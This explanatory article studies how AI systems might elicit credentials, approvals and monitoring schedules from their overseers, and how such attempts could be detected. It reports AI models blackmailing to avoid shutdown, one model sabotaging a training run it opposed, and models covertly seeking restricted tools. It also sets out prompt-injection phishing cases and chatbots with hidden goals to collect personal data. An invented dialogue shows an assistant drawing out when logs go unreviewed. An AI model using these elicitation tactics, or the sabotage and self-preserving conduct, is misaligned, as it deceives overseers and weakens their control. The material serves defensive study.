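# Detecting AI Systems That Elicit Sensitive Information From Their Human Overseers

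## What overseers know and why an AI system might ask for it

Elicitation is the practice of drawing information from someone through conversation without their noticing that anyone is seeking it. Intelligence officers use it at conferences, on site tours and over the internet. For example, a stranger might complain about the accuracy of his own company's sensors until an engineer from a rival firm supplies a better figure, and the engineer may not realize that the stranger wanted it. Elicitation is a form of social engineering, which means getting people to give up information or access by influencing them instead of breaking a technical barrier. Social engineering also includes direct requests, such as when a caller poses as the IT department and asks a clerk for a password.

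Elicitation has become a concern for AI because people now work with AI systems much as they work with colleagues. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run code, send messages and read files. It may spend a long time on a task and talk with several people while doing it. Some of those people are its overseers, meaning anyone who instructs the system, supervises it, tests it, approves its actions or can stop it. Overseers hold privileged information, which is anything they know or can grant that the system is not authorised to have. A capable system could in principle try to get this information through conversation. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether that would work and whether anyone would notice.

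### Elicitation and its neighbours

NCIS, the US Navy's criminal investigation service, describes elicitation in a 2013 leaflet as using ordinary conversation to get targeted information out of a person while hiding the conversation's real purpose. The FBI's *Elicitation Techniques* instead describes the elicitor as avoiding suspicion "that specific facts are being sought". The two descriptions give different results if, for example, an AI assistant asks for a phone number and gives a false reason. The user can see that the assistant is asking for a phone number, so this is hardly elicitation on the FBI's wording, but it is on the Navy's because the purpose stays hidden. The Navy's broader reading is more useful for AI systems, partly because some of the best demonstrations rely on a pretext, and partly because the overseer has the same problem either way, which is seeing the words but not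 the purpose behind them.

When an AI system makes a plain request, its overseer knows what it is asking for and why. For example, if a coding agent stops and writes that it needs a token for the test database to finish a migration, the engineer can refuse or grant narrower access.

Blackmail is different again, because it works only if the victim understands it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) starts from earlier tests in which models from across the industry, facing fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since trained much of this behavior out of them. In one experiment, training on documents about the principles Claude should follow and on stories of AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The Next Web (2026) reported that every Claude model since October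 2025 has scored zero on the evaluation.

That result is reassuring about blackmail but less so about elicitation, which leaves no threat in the transcript for a grader to find. Kutasov and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about the zero rate. Training on similar scenarios brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but the model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did. Elicitation can also enable blackmail, since a blackmailer needs a damaging fact and a friendly conversation is one way to get it.

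Much of the AI literature uses "elicitation" to mean people extracting information from models, rather than models extracting it from people. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers trained models to act on a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it, and then compared techniques for getting the fact out. Wei and Xue (2025), in *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, tried to extract the hidden instructions from 10,000 custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that outside builders configure with their own instructions. More than 98.8% of them revealed those instructions in response to one or more carefully worded prompts.

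### What an overseer can give away

Privileged information varies widely, and some of it would never be marked confidential. Some of the examples here come from scenarios in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which looked for bad behaviour in models from six developers by placing them in simulated workplaces.

- Credentials: passwords, keys, access tokens. An agent with permission to read a customer database might ask an engineer for the administrator's key, which would let it alter the records too.
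- Approvals. An overseer grants these instead of telling them, so talking someone into one is social engineering more than elicitation in the narrow sense. In one of the simulations a company founder could not properly notify investors of a payout until a lawyer had signed off on the figure. An offhand "looks about right" from that lawyer, in reply to a casual question, would have been worth a good deal to an agent with orders to send the notice.
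- How and when people monitor the system. "Does anyone read the overnight logs, or just the morning summary?" is a sensible thing to ask when deciding where to write an error message. The answer also marks out the hours when nobody is looking.
- Whether a situation is a test. An agent might ask a colleague if the customer accounts in front of it are real or dummies. A model that recognises an evaluation may behave differently in it, and in one scenario Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, wrote in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in one. An overseer who settled the matter would spoil the test.
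- Plans to change a system or shut it down. In that same scenario Gemini learned from the team's chat messages that a training run it had objected to would start at 22:00. In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe at length, it planted a file of zeros for the training job to load, so that the job finished normally and had none of its intended effect. Gemini had access to the messages and did not need to ask anyone. A colleague's answer to a question about the schedule would have served just as well.
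- Personal facts that give leverage. According to NCIS, foreign intelligence services want to know what might motivate a person to give up inside information, and details about colleagues and morale are valuable to them as well. An engineer who tells an assistant late one evening about her debts, or about how much she resents her manager, has disclosed something of this sort.

### Where an attempt can come from

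Whoever configures an AI system can give it a goal that its users don't know about. *Power of Words* (2025) describes two such cases. In the first, a student asked an assistant for advice on managing time before final exams. The assistant, which had a hidden goal of collecting private details, first gave sound advice about a well-known study technique. When the student admitted to being distracted by a game, it offered "personalized reminders", a service that did not exist, and got the student's phone number. In the second, the assistant asked for a more sensitive credential on the pretext of integration with the company's systems. The user cited a policy and firmly refused, and the assistant immediately dropped the subject and went back to being helpful.

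To an overseer, a planted goal looks like a useful conversation with one slightly off-topic question and an offer that makes answering seem worthwhile. A failed attempt leaves almost no evidence. Custom GPTs provide a cruder commercial parallel. Of the 1,568 Wei and Xue studied that connected to outside services, eight collected personal data, such as email addresses, that their stated function did not require. Because a planted goal is part of the system's configuration, the same odd question should recur with different users. Someone comparing conversations across users might notice this pattern, which no single user would see.

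A third party can take control of a system with an innocent configuration, usually through prompt injection. An outsider hides instructions in a document, web page or email, and the assistant follows them when it reads the text. *The AI Is the Phisher*, a report from the security company Radware, demonstrates this attack on Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT. In its example, a user asked for the cheapest wireless headphones on Amazon. Following the hidden instructions, the assistant built a page that resembled an Amazon checkout, with fields for an email address, password, shipping address and card details, and told the user that the answer was ready. Anything the user typed into the page went to a server that the researchers controlled. Permiso, another security company, simulated a smaller version in which ChatGPT produced a genuine summary of a web page and then added a fake account alert underneath.

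In these cases, the overseer sees an answer to their own question, from an assistant they chose to consult, when they expected one. So the habits people learn for spotting suspicious email, such as checking for an unknown sender or an unexpected login request, don't help much. Better clues are that the request comes just after the assistant has read outside content, and that it directs the overseer out of the conversation to a link, a file or a form. When Radware later retested both products, the attack no longer worked on either, which suggests the companies fixed those particular vulnerabilities. However, any assistant that reads outside content and can give its user a link is open to some variant of the attack.

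An AI system may also ask for sensitive information without anyone directing it to, because it needs something for a task and a person has it. Its aim need not be sinister, where "aim" means only what its behaviour tends towards and assumes nothing about an inner life. An agent told to finish a migration by Friday might get past a permission block by asking the right engineer a friendly question. A system that pursues something its overseers have ruled out, as Gemini did with the training run, is more worrying.

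There is little direct evidence of elicitation from this source. One of the four failures that Lynch and colleagues report is models coaching humans to disclose confidential information. They connect it with whistleblowing, which sends information to outsiders rather than to the model, so it is closely related to elicitation but may not be a case of it. It does show a model steering what a person reveals. All of this happened in simulations that the researchers deliberately searched for failures, so the frequencies are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use.

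An attempt that arises from the system's own task would probably be the hardest to spot, because the question fits the job. An overseer might notice that the question follows a refusal, goes to a different person after the first one said no, or covers more than the blocked step needs. The reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, can be more revealing. Gemini wrote in its trace that it had to "intervene subtly". But the person in the conversation often sees only the question, and Lynch and colleagues treat traces with caution because the reasoning in them may not reflect what drove the behaviour.

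### AI systems as insiders

An insider is a person or system with legitimate access that could be put to unauthorised use. In June 2026 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published a memorandum urging the US government to treat AI models in sensitive posts as insiders. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reduces the official American account of insider risk to two elements. The insider has authorised access to something important, such as information, networks, equipment or personnel, and then does something that can damage national security, whether on purpose or by accident.

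As evidence of access, Pistillo and colleagues cite AI models on the US military's classified networks and GenAI.mil, a military AI platform with more than 1.3 million users. Their evidence of damaging actions comes mostly from laboratory findings that models have leaked information to outsiders, blackmailed people, sabotaged work and tried to copy themselves elsewhere. Models have also covertly sought tools that were off limits and lied to their overseers, which would make the other harms worse or harder to detect. They conclude in their memorandum that the potential risk is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that human staff pose. But most existing rules define an insider as a person, so AI models may fall outside them. Pistillo and colleagues call this a coverage gap and think it could make the models the greater danger, since programmes for catching human insiders are already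 running. They recommend adversarial testing in conditions close to the real job, continuous monitoring that can report and block actions, and controls that still work if a model gets past both the testing and the monitoring.

The memorandum's argument about access is stronger than its argument about behaviour. It shows that AI models can have the same access as human staff and could cause the same kinds of harm. But it includes the caveat that a model may not behave in deployment as it does in a controlled adversarial test, so "functionally indistinguishable" claims more than the memorandum establishes. How likely the harm is remains open, and the memorandum gives no numerical estimate.

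Elicitation is also missing from their catalogue of harmful actions, which is a little surprising because their list of what models can reach includes "cleared personnel". An AI insider that can chat with cleared staff could widen its access without touching a technical barrier. The insider frame is useful here mainly because it shifts attention from break-ins to how a trusted party uses that trust.

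### Why most such questions are innocent

Useful assistants have to ask for sensitive things, so a detector cannot treat every such request as an attack. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined half a million completed turns of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to see why it stops work. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 12% of stops were requests for missing credentials, tokens or access, and 11% were requests for approval or confirmation. Nearly a quarter of the stops were therefore requests for things an elicitor would also want. Claude sorted the reasons into categories, so the percentages are approximate. The agent also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

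Developers encourage AI systems to ask for clarification. Anthropic trains Claude on ambiguous situations and reinforces the choice to pause instead of assuming, while trying to avoid an agent that stops at every possible question. The benefit of asking can be large, and a rule against it would lose that benefit. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests in which agents receive incomplete or ambiguous instructions, estimates that clarification would raise the success rate by about 15 percentage points where the goal itself was unclear.

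One natural response is a need-to-know test, which checks whether the assigned task requires the information requested. The test is reasonable, but innocent agents often fail it. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out errands in a web browser for simulated users. The agents asked 609 questions, only 24% of which were about a requirement the user had left out. None of the agents had a hidden goal, yet a strict need-to-know test could have flagged the other 76% of questions. Most of those had nothing to do with secrets, so a test that covered only credentials or monitoring arrangements might raise fewer false alarms.

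The wording of a request does not show why the system is asking either. Surface features are what is visible in a message's text, such as keywords, direct requests, flattery or urgency. "Could you send me the staging key?" has the same surface features whether the agent needs the key for its task or for something else. Purpose monitoring instead judges a request by what it is for, using the task, the conversation history or the system's reasoning. This is a more direct way to assess why the system is asking, but it requires much more information and a judgement that can be wrong.

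Recall and the false-positive rate describe how well any such monitor performs. Recall is the share of real elicitation attempts that the monitor flags. If 20 conversations contain an attempt and the monitor flags 15 of them, its recall is 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent conversations that it flags, so a monitor that flags 30 innocent conversations out of 1,000 has a false-positive rate of 3%. Neither figure means much without the other, because a monitor that flags every conversation has perfect recall but is useless, since it also flags all the innocent ones.

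The base rate is the share of all conversations that contain an elicitation attempt. It depends on the setting rather than the monitor, and when it is very low, most alarms can be false even if the false-positive rate is small. The Claude Code figures do not provide this rate because they count how often an agent asked for credentials or approval, without identifying how many of those requests, if any, had a purpose the user could not see.

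## How intelligence officers draw out information in conversation

Many of the methods that intelligence officers use in conversation involve no explicit request, unlike a coding agent asking its overseer for a token. The FBI and NCIS publish short guides to these methods for people who might become targets. A third guide, *Elicitation*, comes from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which takes reports of suspicious contacts from companies that do classified work. The guides share much of their material, including some example lines, but contain no evidence of how well any technique works. The best evidence comes from a series of experiments by psychologists on the methods of one German interrogator.

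### The techniques in the official guides

Most of the techniques depend on the target's good manners or professional pride. The FBI lists ten tendencies that an elicitor may exploit, including wanting to be helpful and underestimating the value of information. It lists the techniques separately, so readers have to infer which tendency each one exploits.

An elicitor can make a deliberate false statement to exploit people's tendency to correct others. The FBI's example is "Everybody knows that process won't work", which is most effective on someone who knows that the process does work. DCSA describes a variant for specialists, in which the elicitor cites somebody else's research to a person who knows the field. Feigned disbelief exploits people's wish to defend their position and persuade the other person. An engineer who hears "There's no way you could design and produce this that fast!"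 may well explain how the team did it. Criticizing a person's employer or project has a similar effect but provokes a more heated response.

Flattery exploits people's wish to feel appreciated, as in "I bet you were the key person in designing this new product." Modesty offers little protection because, as DCSA points out, people who respond to praise by giving the credit to others are still talking about the subject that interests the elicitor. According to CREST, a British centre for security research, flattery makes targets more cooperative and makes them like the flatterer more, even when they see through it, though CREST's one-line summary gives no figures.

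Feigned ignorance ("How does this thing work?") exploits people's habit of teaching. DCSA reports that elicitors often try it on academics, because explaining things puts them in a familiar frame of mind. A senior engineer who spends half the week helping newcomers is probably susceptible too, and may treat an AI assistant that claims not to know the codebase as another newcomer.

Elicitors trade confidences to make the target feel obliged to share something in return. They open with something like "Just between you and me" and then share a detail that sounds confidential. The stranger who complained about his own company's sensors was doing this. NCIS notes that the detail may be false, in which case the elicitor reveals nothing confidential.

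Word repetition exploits people's tendency to keep talking when someone seems interested. An engineer mentions a figure, the elicitor replies "3,000 meter range, huh?", and the engineer says more. A sympathetic listener can do as well by exploiting the tendency to complain. In DCSA's example, a sigh about being behind at work prompts the other person to talk about missed schedules and staff shortages.

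An elicitor can structure a conversation to move from general topics to a specific point and back, using the other techniques along the way. In the FBI's example, the conversation starts with the economy and moves through government spending and defence cuts to the question "what will happen to your X program if there are budget cuts?" A skilled elicitor then returns to general topics. The brochure does not name the habit this technique exploits, but the most likely one is people's reluctance to be suspicious, since each step follows naturally from the one before and there is no obvious point at which a polite person would stop. Returning to general topics presumably helps as well, because the sensitive part is then not the last thing the target remembers.

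Elicitors use a technique called bracketing to learn numbers. The elicitor offers a high and a low figure, and the target says where the true figure lies between them. Even a vague reply is useful because, as DCSA explains, an elicitor who hears "a little more than that" from one person can adjust the bracket for the next target.

### Hanns Scharff's method

Hanns Scharff (1907–1992) interrogated captured American and British pilots for the German air force during the Second World War. He was friendly, took prisoners for walks and rarely asked about what he wanted to know. *Eliciting Information from Sources and Suspects* (May, 2017) quotes Hub Zemke, an American colonel who was sure that Scharff had got something out of him but hadn't "the slightest idea what".

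Nesvarova's *Secrets of the 'Master Interrogator'* reprints one of Scharff's conversations from a biography. Scharff wanted to know why American fighter pilots fired white tracer bullets shortly before they turned for home. On a walk with a captured lieutenant, Richard Price, he remarked that it was a pity American industry had run out of the chemicals for red tracers, since the white ones must be hard to follow. Price told him he was nuts and explained that the white tracers warned a pilot that he had just fired the last of his ammunition. Scharff got the answer by making a false statement, without asking a question, and German pilots could now tell when an opponent's guns were empty.

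The psychologists Pär Anders Granhag, Simon Oleszkiewicz and several colleagues broke Scharff's practice down into tactics others could learn. In an article for CREST, Oleszkiewicz starts from three rules that Scharff noticed prisoners following: they said little, they tried to work out what the interrogator was after so that they could withhold it, and they saw no point in hiding what he already knew.

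Scharff countered the first rule by being friendly and not pressing for answers. He told stories with openings where a prisoner could add a detail without feeling that he was answering an interrogator. The third rule gave Scharff his main advantage. He often began with a long and accurate account of what he already knew, a tactic the researchers call the illusion of knowing it all. A prisoner who wanted to seem at all cooperative then had to add something new. The prisoner might also assume that Scharff knew more than he had said, and mention a new fact thinking Scharff already knew it.

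Scharff hid his interest in a particular fact by making a claim and letting the prisoner confirm or deny it. Confirming "The attack is on the 27th" requires less of a prisoner than answering "When is the attack?", and nodding hardly feels like informing. When a prisoner revealed something new, Scharff treated it as unimportant or already known.

The illusion that the interviewer already knows most of the story seems to work better when the interviewer does not announce it. May and Granhag (2016), in *Using the Scharff-technique to elicit information*, ran two experiments with 60 participants each. In one version, the interviewer claimed to have most of the important information already, then presented it. In the other, the interviewer presented it without making that claim. Participants who heard no announcement thought the interviewer knew more and searched less actively for gaps in the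 interviewer's knowledge, apparently because announcing the knowledge prompts people to test it.

### What the experiments found

Most of the experiments use the same role-play. Participants read about a group planning a terrorist attack, then play a source with ties to the group who talks to a police contact. They need to reveal enough to earn the police's help without betraying the group. The usual comparison is the direct approach, a mixture of open and specific questions that interviewers should start with under US Army guidance.

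May gives a full account of one such experiment, run with Granhag on 93 psychology students in Kiel. Each student had 24 facts about a planned bombing, and the interviewer already knew 12 of them. In the two Scharff versions, the interviewer sympathised with the source, recited the 12 known facts, made three claims and asked two open questions. These two versions differed only in whether the claims came before or after the first open question. In the direct version, the interviewer recited nothing and asked specific questions instead of making claims, repeating any that the source did not answer.

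| Average per source | Scharff, open question first | Scharff, claims first | Direct approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| New facts revealed, out of 12 | 4.00 | 4.50 | 1.84 |
| New facts the source believed they had revealed | 3.22 | 3.20 | 4.39 |
| Difficulty of telling what the interviewer wanted, from 1 to 7 | 4.50 | 4.47 | 3.29 |
| Facts the source thought the interviewer already had (true figure 12) | 11.56 | 11.13 | 4.13 |

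The Scharff interviewers got more than twice as much information as the direct interviewers, from sources who thought they had revealed less. About two thirds of the Scharff sources underestimated how much they had revealed, while 87% of the sources in the direct version overestimated it. The Scharff interviews lasted about twice as long, but mostly because of the recital, so the sources had little extra time to talk.

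Most of the gain came from an open question. After the recital, the interviewer asked, "So how can you help us with additional information?", and sources revealed an average of 2.28 new facts in one Scharff version and 2.73 in the other, compared with 0.58 after the first open request in the direct version. The claims contributed much less, and they also required a correct guess. For instance, the interviewer stated the right date for the attack, and a source who replied "right" counted as having revealed it. A real elicitor who didn't know the date could not have made that claim.

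The comparison also somewhat favored the Scharff technique. The direct interviewer began by asking how the source was and then said, "just tell me what you know about the situation!" A warmer interviewer with the same questions might have done better, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the recital from the effect of the interviewer's manner. The figures for how well the interviewer hid the objective are even weaker evidence, because they measure how hard sources found it to tell what the interviewer wanted, not whether they guessed correctly.

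*Eliciting human intelligence* (Oleszkiewicz, 2016) reports three more experiments comparing the Scharff technique with the direct approach. In the first, conducted by phone with 60 participants, the technique drew out more new information, and sources underestimated how much they had contributed. The second used face-to-face interviews with 119 participants, who were free to lie. Interviewers who made only correct claims learned more than those who asked directly and those who mixed correct claims with false ones. The third varied how willing 200 sources were to talk and how much they could tell. The technique did better overall, particularly with the less willing sources. In the second and third experiments, sources also found it harder to tell what the interviewer wanted.

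*Eliciting Intelligence Using the Scharff-Technique* (May, Granhag and Oleszkiewicz, 2014), a study with 90 participants, found that false claims for the source to deny were also worse at hiding the interviewer's aims than claims for the source to confirm. But in the tracer story, a false claim worked. This may be because an error reveals a gap in the interviewer's knowledge, and a source who has been told to ration information is looking for gaps, while Price, who was out for a walk, may not have been.

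Not every experiment favoured the technique. May reports that in the first of the series, it got about as much new information as open questions alone or specific questions alone, and that the researchers blamed a muddled delivery of the recital and the claims. In *Eliciting information from small cells of sources*, by Granhag, Oleszkiewicz and Kleinman, 180 participants prepared in groups of three before their individual interviews, and the technique and the direct approach again got equal amounts of information. The evidence on hiding the objective is also mixed. Oleszkiewicz's article for CREST says the technique is consistently better at this, but May reports two early experiments that found no difference from the direct approach.

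Luke (2020), in *A meta-analytic review of experimental tests of the interrogation technique*, pooled the experiments and concluded that the technique gets more new information, makes the interviewer seem more knowledgeable and leads people to underestimate what they have revealed. Luke also called for measures that correspond more clearly to practical results. A count of facts, for example, gives a trivial detail the same weight as the location of a bomb.

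Practicing officers can learn the method. Oleszkiewicz, Granhag and Kleinman (2017), in *Eliciting information from human sources*, studied 64 Norwegian police officers who handle informants and trained half of them in it. Police trainees played the sources. The trained officers asked few or no explicit questions, seemed less eager for information, and collected more of it than the other officers, who used whatever approach they liked.

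It is less certain how far this carries over to an engineer talking with an AI system. CREST notes that most research on elicitation uses undergraduates and that common techniques seem to work less well on people of other ages and cultures. The sources in these role-plays also knew that the police wanted information, but not which facts mattered, whereas an overseer chatting with an assistant may not suspect that it is seeking information. That should make the overseer easier to draw out. But the sources had a reason to say something new, since they had to earn the police's help, and an engineer at work is under no such pressure. Experiments in which chatbots use some of these techniques on ordinary users are a closer match.

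Scharff had to study files to seem well informed, but an AI assistant has this advantage from the start. It may have read the design documents, the tickets and the team's messages, and its users know this, so they could easily assume that it already has a fact it was never given.

### An engineer and a coding assistant

In the following invented exchange, Marta, an engineer, is working with a coding assistant to speed up a set of tests. Someone has planted a second goal in the assistant's configuration: to find out how much of its activity people review.

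The assistant opens with a general remark and then flatters Marta. It writes, "Builds are slower across the whole team this month, and your caching is the only reason they aren't worse." Marta replies that the caching took her most of the spring.

The assistant then moves the conversation closer to the sensitive topic. "Some of the delay is logging. The jobs record every command I run and copy the output to the security team's folder." Both facts are in the project's documentation, and the assistant states them to create the illusion of knowing it all on a small scale. Marta agrees, and says the logs are enormous.

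"They have to be, since someone reads every line before a release" is the deliberate false statement, and Marta can't resist correcting it. "Ha, no," she writes. "They read a sample."

The assistant uses only word repetition, writing "A sample." Marta explains that the sample is about one session in twenty, and none at weekends, because nobody is on duty then.

The assistant ignores the new information and returns to the general topic. It says, "I'll leave the log format alone, then. The slowest test waits for the database, and I can get that under four seconds." Marta thanks it and goes to lunch.

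She has disclosed the review rate and the days when there is no review, and the assistant has not asked her any questions. An assistant with no hidden goal could have written the same lines if it had been wrong about how the security team works. To show that the false statement was deliberate, an investigator would need evidence from outside the exchange, such as a document the assistant had read that described the sampling.

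### Which techniques leave a question behind

A monitor that looks for questions about sensitive subjects would catch some of these techniques and miss others. The table sorts them by whether the transcript would normally contain such a question, although an elicitor can use most of them with or without one.

| Technique | Visible question? | What the transcript shows |
|---|---|---|
| Feigned ignorance | Usually | A request for an explanation, often broader than the fact the elicitor wants |
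| General to specific and back | Usually one | A question on the sensitive point, with harmless talk on both sides of it |
| Trading confidences | Often | A disclosure by the elicitor, then "Are yours any better?" or a pause |
| Bracketing | Sometimes | Two figures, as a guess or as a question |
| Recital of known facts | Often one | A long summary, then an open invitation to add to it |
| Flattery | Not needed | Praise for work near the subject |
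| Deliberate false statement | No | An error, then a correction from the target |
| Feigned disbelief | No | A doubt, then a defence from the target |
| Word repetition | No, or only a question mark | The target's own words |
| Claim to confirm or deny | No | A statement, then a "yes" or "no" |

Another technique is to get the target to ask a question. In what the FBI calls a provocative statement, the elicitor says something like "I could kick myself for not taking that job offer", and the target asks why. Whatever the elicitor says next then looks like an answer. NCIS advises people that whoever asks the questions controls the conversation. That is sound advice against an interrogator, but it doesn't help against this technique because the target is the one asking.

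Even when an elicitor openly asks a question, it may not mention the information they want. The FBI gives the example of a question about the catering at an office party, which can reveal how outside vendors get into the building. A monitor with a list of sensitive words would not flag this question. In the Kiel experiment, the open-ended question that produced most of the new facts didn't mention any of them either.

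The target's side of the transcript is more informative because, when a technique works, the privileged information appears there in plain words, whether or not a question came before it. A monitor that knows which facts are privileged could look for them. In Marta's case, it would find the review rate right after a false statement about reviews, but only once she had disclosed it, and it would still have to distinguish elicitation from an honest mistake. NCIS answers "You don't know, really" to the question of how a person can tell whether a conversation is merely social or has a purpose.

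## How much AI systems can get people to disclose

In the Scharff experiments the interviewers were human, and the sources knew the police wanted information from them. Several teams have since run experiments in which a language model asks the questions, usually of people who think they are having an ordinary conversation. Most participants were paid volunteers or students giving away personal details, so the results apply more to the public than to overseers. In one experiment, however, researchers asked participants to protect a password.

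### Four chatbots and 502 volunteers

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve chatbots, made by running four sets of instructions on each of three models. The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and told them only that the study was about their experience of talking to a chatbot. Each person talked to one randomly chosen chatbot about any topic they liked. After removing people who failed attention checks, barely used the chatbot or gave the same answer to every survey question, the researchers had 502 participants, with 40 to 45 per chatbot.

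The benign chatbot had no instructions to collect personal information. The direct chatbot openly asked for it throughout the conversation. The user-benefit chatbot dealt with the user's request before asking. The reciprocal chatbot did the same but added sympathy, reassurance and short stories about other people's experiences, so it most resembles the officer who trades confidences. The models were the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3 and a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral. All three are weak by current standards.

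A separate language model then counted the items of personal information in each conversation, using 103 categories that ranged from names to credit card numbers. One of the researchers coded 60 conversations by hand and largely agreed with the model's counts.

| Chatbot | Personal information collected | Trust, compared with the benign chatbot | People confirmed to have given false data (40 in all) |
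|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Almost none | – | 3 |
| Direct | Most, level with user-benefit | Lower | 16 |
| User-benefit | Most, level with direct | Lower | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Less than direct, more than benign | No significant difference | 4 |

The reciprocal chatbot collected significantly less information than the direct and user-benefit chatbots, although the abstract calls its strategy the most effective. Its advantage was that people trusted it about as much as the benign chatbot, saw less privacy risk in it than in the other two malicious chatbots, and rarely lied to it.

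The evidence about lying is better than usual for a survey. Participants said afterwards whether they had given false information, and Zhan and colleagues checked a sample of the conversations against Prolific's demographic records. Of the 61 people they could check, 57 had correctly reported whether they lied. The low number of liars in the benign group is not very informative, because people who disclose almost nothing have little to falsify. The reciprocal chatbot collected a good deal of information, so the contrast between its 4 liars and the direct chatbot's 16 is more informative.

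All three malicious chatbots asked for personal data in a similar share of their conversations, so the reciprocal one did not earn people's trust just by asking less often. Its questions followed more naturally from what the person had just said. People expressed discomfort in about a third of conversations with the direct chatbot and a fifth of those with the user-benefit chatbot, and one person said it felt like an interrogation. People rarely complained about the reciprocal chatbot, though a few found its anecdotes inauthentic.

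Someone building marketing profiles might prefer the direct chatbot despite the false entries. An elicitor who wants a password or a monitoring schedule needs one true answer and a target who won't mention the conversation to anyone. The reciprocal chatbot is more dangerous for that purpose, even though it collects less.

The user-benefit strategy did no better than asking directly, perhaps because the direct chatbot helped people first in 54% of its conversations even though it wasn't instructed to. The largest model collected more information than either of the smaller ones. People noticed that it asked for too much, but they did not rate it as riskier or less trustworthy. The Mistral model often stopped asking its questions after the first few exchanges, so part of the gap may come from how reliably a model follows its instructions.

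Most of what people gave away was mild. Age, hobbies and country came up most often, and health conditions and income less so.

### The same questions on a web form

Zhan and colleagues gave 50 new volunteers a web form to see how much the conversation itself contributed to disclosure. Volunteers could enter details such as age, city, income and religion in return for a more personalised chat, or skip the form. Only 12 (24%) disclosed anything. The three who filled in every field all gave false information.

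By comparison, 39 of the 40 people who talked to the largest model's user-benefit chatbot disclosed something, as did 40 of the 43 who talked to its reciprocal chatbot. The gap is large enough that conversation very probably makes a real difference, but the comparison overstates it. These two chatbots were the most successful of the twelve, and a single mild detail counts as disclosure. Skipping the form also took one click, whereas talking to the chatbot was the task participants had signed up for. Removing people who barely interacted will also have raised the chatbot figures a little.

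People can disclose too much to a chatbot that has no hidden goal. In *Disclose with Care* (2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 people about a sensitive topic. Oversharing was common, and participants who could edit their transcript afterwards with AI help left less identifying information in it. Such editing protects people from whoever reads the transcript later, but it would not help an overseer whose concern is the AI system itself, since the system has already received the information.

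### Going after one particular fact

The assistant that got a student's phone number by offering fake reminders came from *Power of Words*, an experiment with 84 people in China, mostly university students. Each participant had nine conversations with a chatbot about study, work or daily life. In the targeted half, the chatbot tried to elicit one type of information, such as financial details. In the untargeted half, it tried to elicit personal information of any type.

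The researchers gave the chatbot four strategies: starting with harmless topics and approaching the target gradually, stating a false assumption for the user to correct, appealing to what other people do, and giving a misleading pretext. Some versions used a single strategy throughout, one version chose among them at random, and an adaptive version switched strategies based on the user's responses. The baseline version used none of the four, but it still had the hidden goal and reworded its messages to seem less intrusive.

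The adaptive version got the type of information it sought in 73.3% of conversations, compared with 46% to 63% for the single strategies, 57% for the random version and 32.7% for the baseline. The paper also reports how often people disclosed any personal information at all, which was in 54.8% of conversations with the baseline and 97.3% with the strategies. Because the baseline was also trying to collect information, the 54.8% figure is not the rate for an ordinary assistant.

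These figures are less precise than they look. The paper gives the baseline's success rate as 32.7% in one place and 20.2% in another, and its headline claim of a 205% increase depends on the lower figure. The experiment had two halves and seven versions of the chatbot, so each group averaged about six people. That is enough to show that the strategies helped, but not to rank them confidently.

Success also depended on the type of information the chatbot targeted. It obtained lifestyle details in 98% of the conversations that targeted them, and authenticating information, which people use to prove their identity, in 44% of those that targeted it. When the chatbot had no target, it never obtained authenticating information. Targeted attempts succeeded more often in conversations about study or work than in those about daily life, probably because a work task gives the chatbot more reasons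 to ask.

To protect participants' anonymity, the researchers did not check whether the details were true. Participants said afterwards that they had used genuine information, but the false data in the Prolific experiment is a reason for some caution about their claim.

*Power of Words* concludes that users failed to detect the manipulation. The evidence is indirect, because the questionnaires covered usability, trust, workload and negative feelings, but not whether anyone had suspected a hidden goal. In the targeted half, people rated the adaptive version about as highly as the baseline for usability, trust and satisfaction, and in the untargeted half they rated it higher. Many assumed that the chatbot needed the information to give good advice. One found it "hard to refuse" because the chatbot seemed so enthusiastic. Others complained that some versions wandered off topic, but apparently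 did not guess why. Because the baseline also had a hidden goal, the ratings cannot show how either version would compare with an honest assistant.

The paper also reports that the attack worked equally well with OpenAI's GPT-4o and two Qwen models from Alibaba, one of them small. But GPT-4o wrote every message that participants saw, and the Qwen models only handled steps they didn't see, such as choosing the strategy. So the result doesn't show that a small model could manage the whole conversation alone.

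### Phone calls that ask for a password

The experiment closest to an overseer's position is in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024), where "vishing" means phishing by phone. The researchers connected GPT-4 to speech software so that it could make calls. They had 240 Prolific volunteers play the secretary of an invented company, with the company's details on screen. Each volunteer took three calls without knowing that a machine was making them. Two calls were harmless. In the other, the caller posed as a colleague or business partner and tried to get the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's username and password, or the secretary's social security number.

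The caller asked for the information openly, so this was not elicitation in the narrow sense. Overall, 124 of the 240 volunteers (52%) gave the caller what it asked for. The researchers varied how strongly they warned volunteers beforehand. The table shows how many disclosed each item, calculated from the paper's breakdown of failed calls.

| Instructions beforehand | Chief executive's number (of 20) | Username and password (of 20) | Social security number (of 20) | Total (of 60) |
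|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be professional | 18 | 14 | 14 | 46 (77%) |
| Don't give confidential information to unknown callers | 17 | 8 | 10 | 35 (58%) |
| The same, with examples of what is confidential | 8 | 7 | 8 | 23 (38%) |
| A stronger warning, with news of earlier attacks on the company by phone | 6 | 6 | 8 | 20 (33%) |

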